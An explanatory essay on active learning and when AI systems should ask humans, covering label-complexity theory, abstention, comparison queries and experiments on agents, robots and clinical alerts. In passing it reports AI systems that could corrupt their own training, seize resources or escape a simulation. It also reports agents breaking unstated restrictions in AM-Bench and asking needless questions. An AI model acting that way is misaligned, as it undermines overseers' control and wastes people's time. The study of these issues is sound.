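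This reply assumes that low-stakes mistakes do little harm, even in large numbers. In *Low-stakes alignment*, a later essay, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. People must be able to collect new data and retrain the system before it does anything irreversible, which rules out systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources. He aims for a total loss of order ρk√T over T decisions, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. If T is a million and ρ is one unit, a delay of one decision gives a loss of about 1,000 units. A delay of 1,000 decisions gives a loss of about a million units, the same as taking the largest loss on every decision.

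Someone also has to identify the high-stakes inputs without error. If the learner has to do this, and only a single unknown input is dangerous, it faces the singleton problem again. Operators could avoid this with a broad fixed rule, such as treating every payment as high-stakes, but the learner would then ask about many harmless payments.

The direction of the error also matters. In the procedure for conjunctions, every mistake is a "no" that should have been "yes". Such mistakes are needless refusals if "yes" means that an action is permitted, but missed threats if "yes" means that a photograph shows a threat.

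Another reply is to let the mistakes happen in simulation. In Christiano's 2016 model, a judge can examine any simulated episode before the system acts, and only a real catastrophe counts as failure. Searching every environment for failures would work, but the search is exponential. He suggests replacing it with an adversary trained to find situations where the system fails. If the adversary has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the system has a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without failing, and someone has to judge all 300. *Online Learning 2*, a post on the same problem, points out that allowing failures in training is not valid if the system can escape the simulation.

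### Declining hard cases at a price

When people's answers are noisy, a learner must ask the most questions about inputs on which the answers split almost evenly. For example, if people answer "yes" to an input either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, the learner needs about 680,000 answers to find out which.

*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) lets the learner permanently decline to answer such inputs. An error has a loss of 1, and declining has a loss slightly below the 0.5 average of a coin toss, for example 0.49. In the case above, even the better answer has an average loss of 0.499. Declining therefore has a lower average loss than either answer, and the learner doesn't need any labels to do it.

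For a class with VC dimension d and disagreement coefficient θ, their learner needs on the order of

(dθ/p²) log²(d/(pεδ))

labels, where p is the discount for declining (0.01 at a price of 0.49). If θ is bounded, the count grows with the square of log(1/ε) instead of with 1/ε². This holds for any pattern of noise and even if the right rule is missing from H, although the comparison is then only with the best rule in H.

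The factor of 1/p² can cancel the reduction in labels. For thresholds at ε = 0.001 and δ = 5%, ignoring constants, the formula gives about 4.2 million labels when the penalty for declining is 0.49, while 1/ε² gives a million. At ε = 0.000001, the formula gives 9.2 million and 1/ε² gives a trillion. Lowering the penalty to 0.4 reduces the formula's figure for ε = 0.001 to about 30,000, but the learner may then decline inputs that it could have got right nearly 60% of the time.

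Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm is too slow for most classes. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, give a faster one that fits a regression to the answers and keeps a range of plausible values for the probability of a "yes". At a price of 0.49, it treats an input in one of three ways:

- If the whole range lies between 0.49 and 0.51, it declines without asking.
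- If the whole range lies on one side of 0.5, such as 0.6 to 0.9, it answers without asking.
- Otherwise, for example with a range of 0.3 to 0.8, it asks.

Zhu and Nowak's main guarantee assumes that some function in the learner's class gives the true probabilities. The first step prevents a common waste of questions. A learner that asks whenever it can't tell which side of 0.5 the probability is on will keep asking about true coin tosses, where more answers never help. Zhu and Nowak prove that with B labels, such a learner can have an excess error of order 1/B on problems where theirs reaches a far smaller one.

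The learner needs fewer labels only when it is compared with the best rule that can't decline. Against the best rule that can decline, it must find out whether an input's expected error is just above or just below the penalty for declining, which again takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

A learner that permanently abstains on inputs that are close to a coin toss will also need a person every time a similar input appears, whereas the answer a KWIK learner gets after outputting ⊥ can settle later cases. If 5% of inputs are this close, a system making a million decisions sends 50,000 of them to people, however few labels it needed in training.

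### Asking for more than a label

A label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) also lets the learner ask which of two inputs is further towards "yes", such as which of two films someone liked more.

Comparisons help most where labels alone failed, as with the circle divided into nearly 100 arcs. The closer an input is to the exceptional arc, the closer it is to "no". If the person says that input A is closer to "no" than input B, any exceptional arc must be centred in the half of the circle nearer to A. Each comparison halves the possible locations, so seven comparisons narrow them to 1/128 of the circle. One label in the middle of that stretch then shows whether there is an exception, so the learner asks eight questions instead of almost 100.

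For points scattered across a plane, Kane and colleagues' algorithm works in rounds:

1. Pick 30 unlabelled points at random and ask for their labels.
2. Use up to 30 comparisons to find the "yes" point nearest the boundary and the "no" point nearest the boundary.
3. Draw the wedge that starts at the nearest "yes" point and just contains the other "yes" points. Moving from its tip towards any of them leads away from the boundary, so every point in the wedge must be a "yes". Do the same for "no".
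4. Repeat with the points that are still unlabelled.

Each round has at least a 50% chance of labelling half the remaining points, so labelling a million points takes at most about 2,400 questions on average. A learner that asks only for labels may have to ask about nearly every point.

Comparison questions can fail to help in three dimensions. Kane and colleagues construct a set of points where each candidate boundary cuts off a different single point, yet all the boundaries rank the points in the same order. Comparisons then give no information about which boundary is correct, and the learner may have to ask for the label of nearly every point. Comparisons do help if the inputs have short descriptions or don't come too close to the boundary. With N yes/no features, learning a linear separator's answer for all 2^N combinations takes about N² questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 30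 features, that is about 900 questions, compared with over a billion if the learner asked for every label.

Hopkins and colleagues show that random inputs also avoid the problem if their distribution has no extreme outliers and doesn't bunch up near any one boundary. A learner that never guesses and flags at most a share ε of inputs then needs about d log²(1/ε) questions in d dimensions. At a flag rate of 10%, this is about 58 questions in 11 dimensions and 164 in 31. With labels alone, the minimums were 100,000 and 10¹⁵. All these figures omit constants and some other factors. The learner still has to choose its questions, because with comparisons between randomly drawn inputs it would need at least 1/ε of them.

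All of these counts assume that people can reliably rank inputs by the same weighted sum that defines the boundary. That seems reasonable for films, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for one photograph to be further towards "tank" than another.

A learner can also ask a person to find an example that it gets wrong. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016), a search request returns a labelled input that every rule in the version space misclassifies, or nothing if there isn't one. If the correct rule says "yes" to only one 30-bit input, a learner that starts with only the rule "always no" can find that input with one search request, instead of asking up to a billion questions.

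Such a request can also reveal that the right rule is missing from H. In the earlier example of tanks that are hard to spot, the learner was left with only "tank+trees" and would never have asked again. A search would find the tank on open ground under cloud, which proves that H is too simple. Similarly, a photograph of a clouded tank would show that the brightness rules in Yudkowsky's system can't be right. However, searching is more work for the person, and an empty result is reliable only if the search was thorough, since somebody who has never thought of the dangerous exception won't find it.

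A learner gets the most information by asking for the concept itself. Picking out one rule in a million takes 20 yes/no questions, but a person who says "tanks, whatever the weather" could do it in one answer. Kane and colleagues warn that arbitrary questions are useless in practice, because people can answer only certain kinds of question well. They cite 1992 experiments by Lang and Baum in which very rich queries performed poorly. Naming a concept also leaves its boundary unsettled, since a half-built tank may or may not count as a tank. In the earlier example of three concepts that each take up to 100 questions to learn, naming the right one reduces the maximum from 302 questions to 101.

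### A good prior

All the worst-case counts treat every rule in H as equally worth ruling out. A prior instead gives each rule a probability before the learner has any answers, and a language model trained on human writing might supply this prior. Suppose ten of a million rules have a probability of 9% each, and the other 999,990 share the remaining 10% equally.

If the learner can ask any yes/no question, it should first ask whether the intended rule is among those the prior makes most likely. Finding the rule this way takes 6.1 questions on average if the prior is accurate, compared with 20 if all the rules are equally likely. A learner that always guesses can use the same prior by predicting whichever answer has more total probability. Each mistake then removes at least half the remaining probability, so if the intended rule started with probability q, the learner makes at most log₂(1/q)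 mistakes.

| | Intended rule is a favourite | Intended rule is not a favourite | No prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of yes/no questions | 4.4 | 21 | 20 |
| Most mistakes if the learner always guesses | 3 | 23 | 19 |

A wrong prior does little harm here. It adds one question or four mistakes, because the learner never stops considering the unlikely rules.

Unlikely rules raise the average number of questions far more when each question can eliminate only one rule, as with singletons. A learner that checks the most likely rules first will usually finish within ten questions. But in the 10% of cases where the intended rule is one of the unlikely ones, it has to check about 500,000 more rules on average, which raises the overall average to about 50,000 questions. If this happened in only 1% of cases, the average would still be about 5,000.

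To keep the worst-case number of questions small, the learner has to ignore unlikely rules. At most 1/w rules can have a probability of w or more, so a learner that considers only those asks at most 1/w − 1 questions, whatever the order of the inputs. With w = 1%, it keeps the ten favourites in this example and asks at most nine questions. But there is a 10% chance that it has discarded the intended rule, even if the prior is accurate. If the prior is wrong, the chance could be much higher, and the learner may never detect the error, because it won't ask about an input on which all the remaining rules agree.

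The tank parable shows how this could happen. Brightness is a simpler concept than "tank", so suppose that a prior favouring simple rules makes "sun" 1,000 times as likely. The training photographs fit both rules, so the learner still gives "tank" a probability of only about 0.1% when it sees a tank under cloud. If it asks only when its chance of error is above 1%, it will answer "no" without asking, although a single reply would have eliminated "sun". Lowering w far enough to keep every such rule would prevent this mistake, but at w = one in a million the guaranteed maximum is back to 999,999 questions.

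## Experiments with simulated answerers

Experiments can test whether a language model supplies such a prior. They can also measure how many questions a learner needs on ordinary data rather than in the worst case. Most experiments of both kinds use a simulated answerer, a program that gives stored correct labels in place of a person.

### The standard design

*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical active learning experiment works. Researchers take a data set that people have already labelled, set part of it aside for testing, and hide nearly all the other labels. The learner trains on the few visible labels, picks a batch of inputs, receives their labels and trains again. After each round, the researchers measure its accuracy on the test part and plot this against the number of labels revealed. They do the same for a learner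 that picks its inputs at random. If the active learner reaches 90% accuracy after 500 labels and the random one after 1,000, choosing the inputs has halved the number of labels needed.

Because the labels already exist, the simulated answerer is free, instant and always right. A run can use 10,000 labels without anyone getting tired or contradicting themselves, so it doesn't measure how long people take to answer or how often they err. Every input the learner can ask about also has a stored label, so the learner never shows anyone a meaningless picture, unlike Yudkowsky's system, which showed grey fields of pixels.

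A fixed data set is also a poor test of rare exceptions. The test inputs usually come from the same source as the training inputs, and they don't change in response to what the learner does. The network in the tank parable passed this kind of test.

Even as a count of labels, the published figures tend to be too low. Researchers also need labelled examples to tune a model, and *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of active learning in ecology, found that they almost never include these in the reported label count.

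### How much active learning saves over random selection

In the largest comparison so far, Gonsior and colleagues tested 28 implementations of query strategies on 92 data sets with three kinds of model, one of them a small neural network. They also varied the batch size, the starting labels and the split between training and test data, which gave about 4.6 million settings.

They found that the ranking of strategies depends heavily on which settings a researcher tries. Random subsets of their results with fewer than about 2,000 settings often gave very different rankings from the full set. Rankings became dependable only from about 4,000 settings. Of the 17 earlier comparisons they list, five covered fewer than 1,000 settings.

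Results also depended on how a strategy was programmed. Two implementations of the QUIRE strategy gave results with a correlation of only 44.5%. Even two implementations of random selection had a correlation of 78.5%, so a small gain over random selection in a single experiment may be noise.

Many strategies show no gain over random selection. Gonsior and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Evans and colleagues in which random selection beat most strategies in 89% of experiments, and a 2023 benchmark by Lu and colleagues in which more than half the strategies had no significant advantage over random selection.

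With larger neural networks, the best way to choose questions depends on how many labels the learner can request. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) compares methods on five image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When labels are few, the best methods pick inputs that represent the data as a whole. Methods that pick the inputs with the most uncertain predictions catch up as the number of labels grows, and do best when there are many. This is probably because a model trained on few labels gives poor estimates of its own uncertainty. That is a problem for ambiguity-flagging, which relies on those estimates from the start.

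*Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) reports a method for three-dimensional medical scans that beats both random selection and earlier active learning methods across 24 settings (four data sets, three label budgets and two image patch sizes). But a stronger random baseline, weighted towards the foreground of the scans, beats the new method in about 20% of their comparisons, mainly on one data set at the smallest budgets. Training the models for longer increases the new method's advantage.

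The ecology review adds that active learning can do no better than random selection, or even worse, when the learner starts with almost no labels, asks for large batches or meets new kinds of input. In one case it cites, a strategy of picking diverse inputs needed exactly as many labels as random selection. No saving in these comparisons was consistent across every data set, budget and implementation. This roughly matches the theory for rich hypothesis classes, where choosing the questions saved only a constant factor. It is therefore safer for a designer to plan for as many labels as random selection needs.

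### Parsers that answer only when the case is settled

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) tested a learner that must not guess, whereas the learners in these benchmarks guess on every test input. The learner translated English questions into database queries, so that "area of Ohio" becomes area(OH). It assumes that each word always contributes the same symbols to the query, but the training examples don't show which symbols each word contributes.

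As in enumeration, the learner predicts only when all the rules consistent with its training examples agree. There are infinitely many such rules here, so the learner compares two instead of listing them all. It picks one rule from the interior of the consistent set and a second at random from a small ball around the first. If consistent rules disagree about an input, the ones that match the first rule's output form a lower-dimensional slice of the set, and the second rule has zero probability of landing in that slice. So if the two rules agree, all the others do too.

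In the simplest version, the learner can translate a new question if it can build that question by adding and subtracting old ones. "Area of Ohio" is "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa". The KWIK learner in the route-finding example worked out the costs of new roads in the same way.

Khani and colleagues tested this version on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. The learner recovered the right symbols for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%, and every prediction it made was correct. That leaves about 115 questions for a person. The best parser at the time had 91.1% precision and recall, so it would have got about 25 of the 280 wrong, and a person would have to answer more than four questions for each error prevented. Khani and colleagues warn that the two systems aren't strictly comparable,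 because the other parser relied on more hand-designed features.

The perfect precision is also uncertain, because it rests on about 165 complete answers. A system with a true error rate of 1.8% would have a 5% chance of getting them all right. The assumption about words was false for real English, since "largest" means something different for rivers and for cities. To reduce the problem, Khani and colleagues used pairs of adjacent words, merged two symbols and dropped training examples that didn't fit, so making H nearly rich enough took human judgement.

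They also let the learner choose which training questions to have labelled. The learner went through them in order and skipped any it could already build from earlier ones. It reached the same coverage with half as many labels as random selection.

### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, allow a fixed error rate and try to ask as little as possible. Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask:

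1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "not listed here".
2. The model scores each option.
3. The robot keeps every option that scores above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold in advance on 400 situations with known answers, so that the options kept will include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 85%.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

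In kitchen tests with a target of 85%, the robot picked a correct plan 62% of the time without help and 87% of the time with it. It asked for help on 67% of tasks, so in every 100 tasks it made 67 requests to prevent 25 wrong plans. In another test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to someone's preferences. Help raised the rate of correct plans from 41% to 76%, but the robot asked for it on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. If each item takes one step, that is about five requests for each wrong plan prevented.

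Conformal prediction guarantees the success rate but not the number of questions, which depends on the language model. When Ren and colleagues ran the kitchen test in simulation with GPT-3.5, which is biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met the target success rate but asked a question on 86% of tasks.

The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the 400 used to set the threshold and the person always helps faithfully. It also applies only to the average across tasks, so a robot could meet an 85% target even if all its failures were dangerous. For example, one test instruction was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one. Labelling the 400 situations took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks (14 seconds each) and 4 hours for multi-step tasks (36 seconds each).

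### Do language models ask when instructions are incomplete?

Underspecified requests are common. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language-model classifier to find questions without a single clear interpretation. It flagged between 16% and just over 50% of the questions in several widely used question-answering data sets. These data sets still store answers to such questions, so a simulated answerer using those answers would present one interpretation as the only right one.

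Language models that could ask for clarification seldom did so in early tests. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, found that three small models almost never flagged an ambiguous question with a plain prompt. Instructions about ambiguity made them flag questions far more often, but usually lowered their accuracy on clear ones. For the smallest Llama 2 model, accuracy on clear questions in one data set fell from 28% to 5%. Fine-tuning it on about 3,000 examples let it detect ambiguity about as well and kept that accuracy at 27%.

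Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured how often models recognise ambiguity and how often they ask about it. They gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous. When asked just to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

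Making the models act on their judgements wouldn't be enough, because most also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. A model that recognises 70% of the ambiguous questions and half of the clear ones would ask about 615 of the 1,000 questions, and 212 of those requests would be unnecessary.

Agents that carry out long tasks do ask questions, but how often they ask varies greatly. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 285 incomplete tasks by deleting one or two pieces of information from the instructions for tasks in three existing benchmarks. The agents could question a simulated user, a language model that knew what was missing. The table covers two of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (using software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code). A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

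| Benchmark | Model | Runs with a question | Questions per run that had any | Solved without asking | Solved with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 1.73 | 42% | 74% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 1.11 | 39% | 71% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1.05 | 44% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 1.18 | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 1.00 | 79% | 79% |
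| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | None | 73% | 72% |

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same gain of 32 points. Many of GPT-5.2's questions were unnecessary. In 20 of the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, agents could reliably infer the missing detail. Since GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs, at least 17% of its runs included a question on one of these tasks. A language model judge found excessive questions in 38% of 280 GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions. It also found that the other four models each failed to ask something they should have in 21% to 31% of their runs with questions.

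Pu and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the user. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, where the score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passes:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in score from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, and not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
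| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

Removing the description of a busy user added 62 questions and 6.6 points. Describing the user as waiting to help added a further 80 questions but only 2.3 more points. Changing a two- or three-sentence note about the user can thus cut the number of questions by more than half, and most of the benefit comes from the first questions.

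Pu and colleagues had removed only one or two pieces of information, so one or two questions per run is not necessarily an encouraging result. The simulated user also knew exactly what was missing, whereas a real one may not have thought about it. Even so, most models solved fewer tasks than they had with complete instructions.

Ask rates also depend on the test procedure. On incomplete tasks from the remaining benchmark, TheAgentCompany, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which draws on the same tasks, reports 52%, 23% and 0% for the same models. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the task, after they had acted on a guess.

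*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 20,160 runs. It combined each of five models with each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's instructions and tools. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model. On incomplete or ambiguous tasks, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three.

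Agents did worst on tasks where the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on reading certain files. They finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke the missing restriction every time they finished, so their success rate was zero. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang, Li and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task under full instructions. This raised the success rate to 3.2%, which implies that agents asked questions in about 4% of these runs. When the instructions left out the goal instead, the same calculation raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%.

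### Whether pretraining supplies the prior

A useful prior has to give the intended meaning a high probability while leaving enough on the alternatives for the learner to ask when they matter.

Pretraining meets the first requirement reasonably well. In the kitchen tests, the language model's scores usually narrowed the possible actions to about two, so a single multiple-choice answer was enough. The ambiguous questions that Su and Cardie used had an average of 4.3 interpretations. If a model can list them and they are equally likely, about two yes/no questions will identify the right one. These numbers are far smaller than the worst-case counts for a learner that starts without knowing what people usually mean.

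The evidence on the second requirement is much weaker. An agent that never considers a missing restriction is like the learner left with only "tank+trees" in the tank example, because nothing in its version space conflicts with its plan. The zero success rate in *AM-Bench* somewhat overstates the problem, because some of the hidden restrictions may be impossible to guess. But the models in Su and Cardie's tests often failed to ask even when they could recognise the ambiguity, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

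Training can make models ask more often. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to do so asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in the IN3 test set and correctly judged whether to ask on 84% of all the instructions. Pretraining alone therefore gives a model a strong prior over common interpretations but doesn't reliably enable it to judge when to ask. Fine-tuning and conformal prediction can improve that judgment, but both depend on examples chosen in advance, and nobody may have thought to include the ambiguities that matter most for safety. The tests cover trivia, household chores and office software, so they provide little evidence about how good the prior would be for human values.

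## Experiments with human answerers

When people replace the simulated answerer, each question takes someone's time, and some answers are wrong or never arrive. Researchers have measured some of these effects with experts who label advertisements and with volunteers who teach or supervise robots. Hospital records also provide evidence about people whom a computer interrupts thousands of times a year.

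### Expert labels for unsafe advertisements

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, trained language models at Google to recognise advertisements that break its policies, such as clickbait. They compared about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers with a few hundred labels from experts on examples that a program had selected. The selection works in rounds:

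1. A language model with no special training labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign.
2. The program groups similar ads under each label and looks for places where a clickbait group overlaps a benign one.
3. In each overlap, it finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts.
4. Some of the experts' labels train the model and the rest test it. The retrained model starts the next round.

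The rounds end when the model agrees with the experts as much as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving. On both tasks in the experiment, the model stopped improving after five or six rounds, before reaching that level of agreement.

Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount that chance alone would produce. These are the results for the larger of two models, which has 3.25 billion parameters:

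| Task | Expert-labelled training examples | Experts with each other | Crowdworkers with experts | Model trained on crowd labels, with experts | Model trained on expert labels, with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 400–450 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 250 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

A smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters did about as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000. It scored 0.24 and 0.25 on the simpler task and 0.13 both times on the harder one.

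The reported fall from 100,000 labels to under 500 is correct for training examples. The experts gave more answers than that, because they also labelled 150 to 250 test examples and worked in pairs. If both members of a pair rated every example, the harder task took about 800 answers and the simpler one about 1,300. The reduction in training examples was between 220-fold and 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production.

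It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the questions well. The two conditions differed in who answered, which ads they saw, and how many of those ads were violations (about 5% of the crowd's examples and 40% of the experts'). The experiment didn't include a set of randomly chosen ads with expert labels, which would have separated these effects. Krause and Chang say the experts' kappa needs to be above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, which suggests that the quality of the answers matters a lot.

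We can convert kappa into a rough rate of disagreement. If two raters each call 40% of the ads violations, a kappa of 0.81 means they agree on 91% of the ads, and a kappa of 0.41 means they agree on 72%. By this estimate, even experts disagreed on about one in eleven of the ads that the program rated most informative.

### Teaching a robot that asks questions

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) asked 24 people to teach concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot, using pairs of coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, is a pink triangle on top of a square. The six features of a pair are the colour, shape and size of each piece, and every concept is a conjunction, as in the tank example. After one example of a house, 64 rules remain, because each of its six features may or may not be required. Six well-chosen questions are enough in principle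 to find the right rule.

Each person taught the robot in four sessions. In one session the robot asked nothing, and in another it asked for a particular pair after every example. In a third, it asked only when it had learned nothing from the person's last example, or when few informative pairs were left. In the fourth, it asked only when the person said, "Do you have any questions?"

When the robot asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the exact concept. The teachers lost track of which combinations they had covered, even though there were only 552 possible pairs. The robot learned more accurately and needed fewer examples to reach the right rule in all three modes where it asked questions. Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference between those three modes, so a robot may lose little by holding back some of its questions.

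However, the questions didn't save a significant amount of time. People underestimated how much a questioning robot had learned and kept teaching after it had found the right rule. They overestimated how much the silent robot had learned and stopped too early. Label complexity counts only the examples needed to find the rule, but a person keeps answering until something shows them the learner has finished.

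Participants disagreed about constant questions. One found that mode "really easy because I didn't have to think", while others felt bombarded or pushed to the side. When people had to choose between the two modes in which the robot didn't ask constantly, a third preferred to let it decide when to ask, and the rest preferred to invite its questions. Inviting questions may suit a teacher who knows the subject well, but it offers little protection against an ambiguity the teacher hasn't noticed.

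Participants were free to ignore the robot's questions. The robot that asked every time got the highest response rate, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected people to answer a larger share of questions when there were fewer of them. One likely reason is that more of the questions in the other modes were uninformative. The robot could ask people to swap only one piece at a time, so it sometimes had to request a pair it could already classify before it could request one it couldn't. Some participants noticed this, tested the robot on the requested pair instead of labelling it, and found that it could already classify the pair.

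The kind of question matters too. In a later experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz, 72% of participants rated questions about features as the smartest kind, according to Georgia Tech. A feature question, such as whether a house has to be pink, is a small version of asking which concept to learn, which Yudkowsky's tank system never asked.

### Time per answer

A question that is informative for a learner may be slow for a person to answer, since both may struggle with cases near a boundary. Careful selection saves no time if it halves the number of labels but doubles the time each one takes. Cakmak and colleagues cite earlier user studies of how much effort people need to answer different kinds of query, including one by Settles, Craven and Friedland.

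When people annotate text, the time they spend on each item depends heavily on its difficulty and much less on who the annotator is. This supports the worry that informative questions take longer to answer. Even so, active learning can cut annotation hours by more than half compared with random selection on some text tasks. The best selection method can change when researchers count hours instead of labels, so the method that needs the fewest labels may not need the least human time.

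Krause and Chang don't report how long their experts took, but a rough calculation suggests that using experts would save time even if they answered slowly. At 14 seconds each, the rate for single-step tasks in the kitchen experiments, 100,000 crowd labels take 389 hours. The 1,300 expert answers would take that long only if each took 18 minutes. However, an expert's hour costs more than a crowdworker's, and there may be few experts on a particular policy.

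The smaller savings in ordinary benchmarks are much less secure, because modestly harder questions could wipe them out.

### Interruptions during other work

Most people who answer a deployed system's questions will have something else to do. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, studied this situation with ten volunteers who supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. Each robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. When a robot asked for help, the volunteer left the game, steered the robot until it could continue alone, and then returned to the game.

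ThriftyDAgger decides when a robot should ask a human for help. It trains several copies of the robot's control program on slightly different data and asks when their actions disagree, which is a rough sign that the situation is unfamiliar. It also estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task and asks when that chance is low, because a familiar situation can still be difficult, such as when a ring has wedged against a cylinder. The user sets a target rate of interruptions, and the program calculates the thresholds for asking from past data.

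Hoque and colleagues compared it with two older methods in which the robots ask for help, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. In a fourth condition, HG-DAgger, volunteers didn't play the game and instead watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in. These are the averages for a run of 350 time steps:

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Rings threaded | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time (steps) |
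|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (the person watches) | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No card game | Not reported |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted people 64% less often than SafeDAgger, but people took only 23% fewer actions because each interruption lasted about 23 actions instead of 11. The robots nevertheless completed three times as many tasks, and volunteers found almost twice as many pairs of cards.

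One explanation is that switching between tasks has a cost of its own. Hoque and colleagues calculate the burden on a supervisor as

number of interruptions × (time lost to switching + actions per interruption)

If switching adds no steps, the burden is 234 steps for SafeDAgger and 179 for ThriftyDAgger. If each interruption also wastes ten steps, the figures are 455 and 258. A few long questions can therefore be less of a burden than many short ones, and counting only queries or only working minutes would miss part of the difference.

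Even with the best method, volunteers steered a robot for about half of the time steps. The robots started with only 30 demonstrations, so a better-trained fleet might need much less help. Volunteers reported more frustration and mental effort when they had to watch the robots continuously, or when SafeDAgger kept interrupting them, than with the other two methods.

A learner may also miss its target rate. In a separate training run with a target of requests on 1% of time steps, unfamiliar situations triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and a low chance of success triggered one on another 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues regard each rate as approximately within the budget, but together they total 1.94%, nearly twice the target.

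### How people respond to thousands of alerts

These experiments were short. Hospitals provide longer records, because prescribing software warns doctors about drugs that may interact, and doctors can change the prescription or override the warning.

Clinicians usually override drug-drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined results from a review of 44 studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Their paper, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis of 16 articles, put the rate at 90%. Results varied so much between studies that neither average is a good prediction for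 any one hospital.

An override can be correct, and a doctor who overrides an alert may still have heeded it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The two most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If those reasons were sincere, most of the overridden alerts still influenced treatment, but doctors may have picked whatever reason was quickest to select. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, estimates of the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five studies examined patient outcomes.

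Override rates alone can't show whether asking more often makes people respond worse. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York. Each year, the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and nearly 1,000 drug alerts. They accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

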